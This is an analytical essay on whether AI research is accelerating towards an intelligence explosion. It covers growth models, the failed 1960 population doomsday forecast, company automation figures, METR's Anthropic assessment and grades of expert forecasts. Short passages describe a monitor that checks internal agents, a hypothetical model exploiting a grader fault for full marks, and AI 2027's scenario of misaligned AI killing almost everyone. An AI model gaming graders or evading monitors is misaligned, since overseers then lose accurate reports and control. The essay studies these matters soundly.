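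The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in modern economic statistics. In a 2021 paper, he reasoned that information technology could produce one only if it could substitute well enough for other inputs. In that case, the statistics should already show effects such as accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of national income going to the owners of capital. His tests suggested that a singularity was not near, but his data came from before the current generation of AI systems.

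More recent evidence on productivity also shows no general acceleration. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that across countries and periods productivity tends to rise by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. An approaching singularity should instead make the percentage growth rate rise, although Jones and colleagues were not testing for one.

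National statistics would give little warning, however, if a faster mode of growth began in a small sector. In one of Hanson's two versions of the model, as Roodman explains, every mode was already present two million years ago, and the later ones took longer to become large enough to notice. Suppose a new sector starts at a millionth of the size of an economy that doubles every 15 years, and doubles every year itself. The whole economy would grow by 4.8 per cent in the tenth year, compared with 4.7 per cent without the new sector. Growth would reach 5.5 per cent in the fifteenth year and 22 per cent in the twentieth. An economist who looked only at the total would see little change for about fifteen years, even though figures for the new sector would have shown it doubling from the start.

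### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. That day has passed, and the world still has fewer than nine billion people.

Many population models assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population would then be better at overcoming natural hazards, and so it would grow faster. They made the growth rate rise as a power of the population, which leads to the formula

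N = K / τ^k

where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until the critical date. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the values that fitted best. These were K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and a date of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The day in November is simply the decimal part of that date. With k so close to 1, the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

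UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) calls this exponential growth, but an exponentially growing population would not reach infinity on any date. The equation is again the same kind as GovAI's, with an exponent ε of about 1 instead of 0.39.

The typical gap between the curve and the data was about 7 per cent. The proposed feedback between population and technology was probably real, which is one reason the curve fit well. Roodman cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. As long as better technology kept more people alive, and more people produced better technology, growth could keep accelerating.

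Von Foerster and colleagues thought the extrapolation was modest, because it went only 4 per cent beyond the period their data covered. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But by their formula, the population had doubled fewer than five times in the two thousand years their data covered, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69. The first three doublings after 1958 would take about 35, 17 and 9 years.

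The interactive web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the formula, and a date near 2100 with k = 1.17 also matches the data reasonably well by eye, so the good fit did not determine the date. The margin of 5.5 years allowed for scatter around the chosen curve, but not for the possibility that growth would stop following it.

The table compares the formula's value for the middle of each year with the approximate population in that year, in billions.

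| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |

The population was ahead of the forecast for about three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections. Stuart Umpleby's Website lists a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

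Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. IBTimes UK says the population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* puts the divergence around 2000. The forecast and the actual population were close for much of the 1990s, so small differences in the data can move the crossing point by several years.

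Population growth had stopped accelerating much earlier. The formula predicted growth of about 1.7 per cent in 1968 and 3 per cent in 1993. The actual rate peaked at about 2 per cent in the 1960s and then declined. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by UA.News, puts the peak in the early 1960s, only a few years after the forecast appeared. Fast growth in that period had pushed the population above the predicted level, and it stayed above until the 1990s. An AI forecast could go wrong in the same way, with capabilities staying on schedule for years after the feedback had begun to weaken.

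Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, explains why world population growth slowed. The population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because people were having more babies. As fewer children died, families chose to have fewer children, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. The article cites a United Nations projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall.

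Von Foerster and colleagues said that preventing their doomsday would require birth rates to fall by about half, to little more than two children per family, and they expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up a mechanism to control this. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, although no such worldwide mechanism exists. The feedback weakened because parents stopped having larger families as living conditions improved. The corresponding step in AI is a company's decision to use better software for more AI research. Competing companies have strong reasons to keep making that decision, so the failed population forecast is not much evidence that the AI feedback would weaken in the same way.

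## What AI companies' records show so far

Companies' records can show whether better AI software is used for further AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much of their research their models now do. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

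### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AL5 system would identify a problem, decide how to respond, then develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

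The index describes who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose it weights tasks by the time people used to spend on them, and the 26 per cent that Claude leads now takes no time. Research would then be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Collaboration on the remaining tasks would add to that, but the index does not measure how much.

The AL4 threshold can also make a gradual change look sudden. If AI's contribution to a quarter of the tasks grew from just below the threshold to just above it, the headline figure would rise by 25 percentage points, although the division of labour had barely changed. Anthropic also rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal documents that the public cannot read.

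On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success on real tasks and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

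OpenAI's agents worked less in total than its human staff until June, but the ratio is now 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents rather than the number of researchers they could replace.

Similar figures from Anthropic show how large that difference might be. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees by August. But the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If the six-to-one ratio includes this waiting time, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per hour of human work. Setting up and supervising AI also rose from 10 per cent of the interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

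So human attention may already be a bottleneck at Anthropic, and OpenAI's records suggest something similar. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, it found that every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

### From more code to faster research

Code is easier to count than research. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged. Anthropic also found that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out what these figures imply about research.

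Kwa assumed that a line of code is as good and concise as it used to be, then applied standard economic models of how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's job. All the models implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

Eight times as much code could mean much less than eight times as much research. As an invented example, suppose research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of all other work. If the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. But if half of today's lines are padding, useful code has grown only fourfold and output has only doubled. Kwa's result therefore depends heavily on his assumption about quality. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring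 Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, economists and other researchers who studied Anthropic's workforce found that engineers were committing code about five times as often as six months earlier, but cautioned that more code is not necessarily better code.

Even if each researcher produces twice as much, the company's progress may not double, because research also needs compute. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that its compute has also grown significantly since 2025, so the record could be due to more compute, better agents or both.

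Researchers' own impressions vary too much to settle the question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress across the company.

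Anthropic has nevertheless relied on its staff's judgement for an important safety decision. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of its tests of autonomous work could no longer distinguish between strong models, so it based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

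### Tests that run out of difficult tasks

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has a similar problem. It is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model can complete at a stated success rate. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues gave the most advanced model's horizon as 1 hour 10 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate. METR later found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. The second figure uses a lower success rate. It is also only a lower bound, because the model was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

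To estimate a model's horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the longest tasks in the set take people about 16 hours, a model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 100 hours may produce almost the same results. The measure therefore becomes least informative when progress is fastest, unless evaluators can write and check long tasks quickly enough to keep up.

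Scoring choices also matter more near the limit. Suppose a model attempts a long task 100 times. It solves the task properly 45 times, gets full marks by exploiting a fault in the grading program 20 times, and fails 35 times. Its success rate is 65 per cent if the exploits count as successes, 45 per cent if they count as failures, and 56 per cent if the evaluator discards them. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the task is within the model's horizon unless the exploits count as failures. When the set contains few long tasks, this choice can greatly change the estimated horizon.

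An index that combines many tests can keep rising after some of them have reached their maximum scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks and that Epoch AI thinks a faster trend began in early 2024. However, the index has no natural unit, so a different scale could turn steady progress into acceleration, as with Hutter's rescaled chess score. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points per year, which is informative mainly because the index had risen fairly steadily before.

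Outsiders can calculate the index only for models they can test. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released. METR used the AECI for its main estimate.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

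METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The table shows how the estimate varies with the data and method.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
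| Anthropic's earlier figure, in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Lowest and highest results from other choices of analysis | 1.1 and 2.9 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

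The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, progress became 1.9 times as fast. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 13 points a year, the ratio is about 1.5. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR also warns that the index could overstate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check.

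METR also used the company's records to investigate what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. That rules out one obvious alternative explanation to AI feedback, though companies also use compute for experiments. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

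In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The doubling in METR's report doesn't necessarily contradict the card, because it includes causes other than AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, from 1 to 2, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times, which is below Anthropic's twofold threshold. If the true total is 3, the same share gives about 2.6 times, which is well above it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the level of "dramatic acceleration" described in Anthropic's safety policy has probably been reached.

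A doubled pace also doesn't prove that the feedback can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises by 9 per cent with each point on Epoch AI's index, a rate below their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. At that rate, productivity doubles after about eight points (1.09⁸ ≈ 2), so progress could become twice as fast while the feedback was still too weak to keep accelerating it. To find out whether the feedback has crossed the threshold, METR would have to establish how much each further gain in capability adds to research productivity, which one estimate of the current pace cannot show.

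METR's data included three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. In a newsletter, thezvi argues that these models make the acceleration undeniable. With only public models, somebody could still claim that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. The data support a weaker conclusion. Adding the newest models raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9, which is small compared with the width of the confidence interval. But the extra models make a single jump less likely, and nobody outside the company could have known their scores.

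METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

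His reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's interpretation of evidence that METR thinks has several plausible interpretations. A second group of evaluators could examine the same material independently and publish only whether it agreed. This would test METR's judgement without revealing anything useful to competitors.

### Why experts read the same figures differently

Experts might still disagree as they did at the 2025 workshop, even with better access. Toner and colleagues attribute much of that disagreement to different models of how automation affects research, all of which are consistent with a company's progress having doubled.

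| Model | What a doubled pace would mean | What later records would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | An early stage of compounding gains | AI takes over the remaining tasks, and progress keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | A temporary gain before diminishing returns take over | AI does more and more of the work, but progress slows down |
| Amdahl's law | AI has sped up the tasks it can do | People spend most of their time on a fixed set of tasks that AI cannot do |
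| Expanding pie | AI has freed people to do other useful work | People keep taking on new kinds of task |

The records so far fit more than one scenario. At Anthropic, employees' attention seems to limit how much work the agents do, as Amdahl's law would suggest. But the share of AI-led work has also risen quickly, as it would early in an intelligence explosion. People who expect a plateau may argue that companies have automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so rapid progress only means they will reach the harder tasks sooner.

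Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI progresses through a series of research skills, from engineering to running experiments, then proposing ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. If each step takes less time than the one before, it becomes harder to argue that AI can automate only the easy tasks. But they knew of no benchmarks for the last two skills, and expect that there may be little evidence of progress on them until shortly before full automation. OpenAI's finding that agents do very little high-level planning is therefore consistent with both a long plateau and a rapid change that has not yet begun.

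Experiments could answer some narrower questions. Chan and colleagues recommend randomised trials that compare human and AI work on research tasks. Such trials could also show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, though they take much more effort than surveys. A company could also randomly give some of its teams more agents and others more compute. The results would help show whether labour can replace compute, a question that existing estimates leave almost completely open.

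Another dispute is about whether an AI that is good at AI research would be good at much else. To help answer this, Toner and colleagues propose measuring sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task. If sample efficiency rose as AI research became more automated, the resulting systems would probably spread to other fields quickly. If it stayed low, there might be a delay between automation inside companies and large effects outside them, which would give governments time to respond.

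These experiments would not settle the whole disagreement, because a trial this year measures the research process as it is now, and people disagree mainly about the tasks that will remain after further automation. Both sides would also have to commit in advance to what they expect later records to show.

### What reporting and embedded auditors could add

In a September 2026 paper, GovAI proposed that governments require leading AI companies to report how far they have automated research, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI for high-stakes research decisions. It also proposed that auditors work inside the companies to supervise them. The paper's contributors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They think an intelligence explosion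 is far from certain, but warn that there may be little time to act once one begins.

In the earlier paper, Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, including researchers' use of time, the distribution of compute, the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process. No single metric is enough. For example, an increase in high-stakes decisions made by AI systems might be harmless by itself, but it would be worrying if people were also finding more defects in the systems' work.

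Some of these metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Benchmarks reveal almost nothing about this gap, because a company could produce equally capable models whether or not it carefully reviews its agents' work.

Anthropic reported that in August, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked all of their actions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. An embedded auditor could find out by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor stops.

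Company records can also show where resources go when a company slows down part of its work. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to training models of Astra's class by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the reduction and implies that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Much of the computing power had moved to other models, but an outsider who heard about the restrictions might have assumed that they slowed research overall.

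Anthropic similarly disclosed that about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research went to safety work in one week in July, or about 12 per cent of the compute used in AI-driven research. It cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time but little compute. A figure for one week also cannot show whether the share is rising or falling. In the growth models, the outcome depends on how the division between safety and capabilities changes as AI improves, so a regulator would need the same figure repeatedly.

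Companies have carried out only part of what they have promised. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic says it will keep publishing its measurements and plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its employees. METR's investigation resembles this arrangement, but McCandlish said on 5 November that it began earlier and is separate. He did not say whether any of the promised evaluators had started work. He promised a further report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic and on Anthropic's position under its own safety policy. OpenAI has published detailed figures once, intends to continue, and thinks companies should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly.

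OpenAI's agent-workdays and Anthropic's share of AI-led work are not comparable, so they don't show which company has automated more. Toner and colleagues also warn that companies may release information selectively to attract investment. This concern applies to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR did its work.

Compulsory reporting also has drawbacks. Some of the workshop's participants with government experience said that companies already share useful information informally, and that under strict legal duties they might let their lawyers decide what to disclose. Fixed requirements could also become outdated as research changes. Toner and colleagues describe one option in which companies give detailed information to the government in confidence and a more general account to the public. Officials could then examine the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted,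 without revealing it to competitors, though the public would still have to trust the officials' interpretation.

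## Expert forecasts and how they have fared

Company records cover past research, while forecasters try to predict what comes next. Some of their forecasts about AI are now old enough to check.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

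Seventeen participants described much the same path. AI first becomes very good at programming, then does parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But the predictions diverged on what happens after AI becomes an autonomous developer, which is when an intelligence explosion would begin.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

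Each side had an explanation for the other's views, though these explanations don't settle who is right. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies need to impress investors, and some participants noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies.

The interviews are better evidence about people's reasons than about how many researchers hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who accepted came through personal contacts or recommendations. One author devised the categories for analysing the transcripts, and an AI model sorted participants into them for the charts. The counts are also sometimes inconsistent. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to keep their best research systems increasingly to themselves, but according to the results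 section, half of the 20 who answered clearly did.

Some participants named evidence that would change their minds. One company researcher assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every four months and estimated that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away. That would put it in spring 2027, though METR would need longer tasks to confirm it.

### Different events under similar names

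Larger surveys give dates, but for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

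AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that the wording of a question can greatly affect their forecasts. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two forecast dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart.

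The AI Futures Project, a small group that writes forecasts and scenarios, uses a much earlier milestone called the "Automated Coder". It is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the dates shown in the table. Two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, both moved their estimates more than a year earlier in that update.

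| Forecaster | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |

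Definitions explain only part of this spread. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo expected about one year between the full automation of coding and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. Adding these gaps to the dates in the table gives superintelligence in roughly 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2032 for Lifland. Superintelligence is more demanding than the panel's AGI, yet both expected it nearly two decades earlier.

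Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has also made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This separates a technical question from a political one, but it makes the forecasts harder to check. If governments slow development and there is no Automated Coder by 2030, the forecasters may not have been wrong.

Much of the remaining gap is real disagreement. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that a lot of it is about history and philosophy, such as whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating when individual technologies level off. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Even if the experts agreed on a central estimate, they would still forecast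 a wide range of outcomes.

### How one estimate moves the date

The AI Futures Project's simplest model shows how sensitive such dates are to their inputs. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so in the model the excess over 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

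However, nobody knows the present uplift with much confidence. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. If we keep his other two estimates, a starting value of 4 brings the date forward to autumn 2027, and 1.04 pushes it back to spring 2030.

The group made separate estimates from time horizons and from company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is a weak reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

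### Old forecasts that can be checked

Predicted dates for technological transformations have a poor record. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Like the 1960 population forecast, his prediction depended on one growth law continuing to hold. In a 2012 study of old predictions of human-level AI, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' dates contradicted one another and closely resembled those of non-experts and of forecasters who had already been proved wrong. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The study is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it does not show how well people forecast from today's data.

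In recent years, panels of forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, described in a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). A single surprise is weak evidence, since events with an 8.6 per cent chance should happen about one time in twelve. But the institute also concluded from recent benchmark results, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

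Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online compilation, includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it marks as mostly false. It also includes a forecast of a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. No model did. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel also gave 60 per cent, but for AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. If the chance is the same in each of the fifteen years, that is about 6 per cent for the first year. If OpenAI's September 2026 argument about fluid flow holds up, the enthusiast's forecast was less than a year too early, and the panel had thought such an early success unlikely.

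### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain almost fully automates coding in early 2027, China steals its model, and an intelligence explosion produces superintelligence by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and misaligned AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and probably succeeds in aligning its AI.

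In 2021, before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo forecast how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. He expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. This result is less impressive than a record of all his forecasts would be, because the article's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, and people are more likely to revisit a forecast that has gone well.

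In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It judged that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as in its scenario.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
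| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the graders' choices. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories raises the figure from 65 to 75 per cent, largely because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. Time horizons were growing at 104 per cent of the pace in the group's underlying model, but at 66 per cent of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. Readers could see only the graph, so 66 per cent seems the fairer grade.

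An average can also hide opposite results. In a comment on an outside assessment by Second Thoughts, Lifland explained that a score of 80 per cent came from combining revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with company valuations, which had been behind it.

The group repeated the exercise in August and put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the improvement came from dropping some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025.

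The group also graded most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 as on pace. Coding agents became useful but remained unreliable, and AI personal assistants struggled to find users. The group admits that some of the successes were easy. Its account of how companies train models to follow written rules, for instance, was already true in April 2025. The political and social predictions for 2026 did worse. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The group's biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI, though it suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this.

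Nobody can yet grade the predictions that the two endings depend on. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that predictions about benchmarks and revenue are graded rigorously, while the scenario's claims about alignment are essentially unfalsifiable until something goes wrong.

### Why a detailed story is unlikely to be right

If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Each further detail makes the whole scenario less likely, though it may also make it more convincing. Lifland accepts this trade-off in an interview on the AXRP podcast (*50*, 2026). He recalls that the group gave the AIs' goals in the scenario perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right, because any specific prediction about goals was bound to be improbable.

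A scenario that follows the most likely event at every step can still be unlikely as a whole. In Lifland's example, there is a 3 per cent chance each month of something extremely strange happening. In any given month, it probably won't happen, but the chance of going three years without it is only about a third (0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.33). A story with no surprises would therefore be unrealistic, although any particular surprise the writers include will probably be wrong.

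The figure of 11 per cent is right only if the details are independent. Several may depend on a common cause, such as how fast AI improves. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each detail has a 95 per cent chance of being right if it is fast and 65 per cent if it is slow. Each detail still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all ten are right rises to about 31 per cent.

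| Relation between the ten details | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that the last five are right, once the first five are |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 33% |
| Partly dependent on fast or slow progress | 31% | 69% |
| All right or all wrong together | 80% | 100% |

If two details of a story are negatively correlated, such as a public outcry about AI and a government that does not intervene, the chance that both are right is lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

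Early success makes a scenario's later details more believable only if they share a cause with the earlier ones, as the last column of the table shows. The AI Futures Project assumes such a link when it converts a grade into a date. It divides the time the scenario allows for an event by the measured pace, so at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the explosion it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

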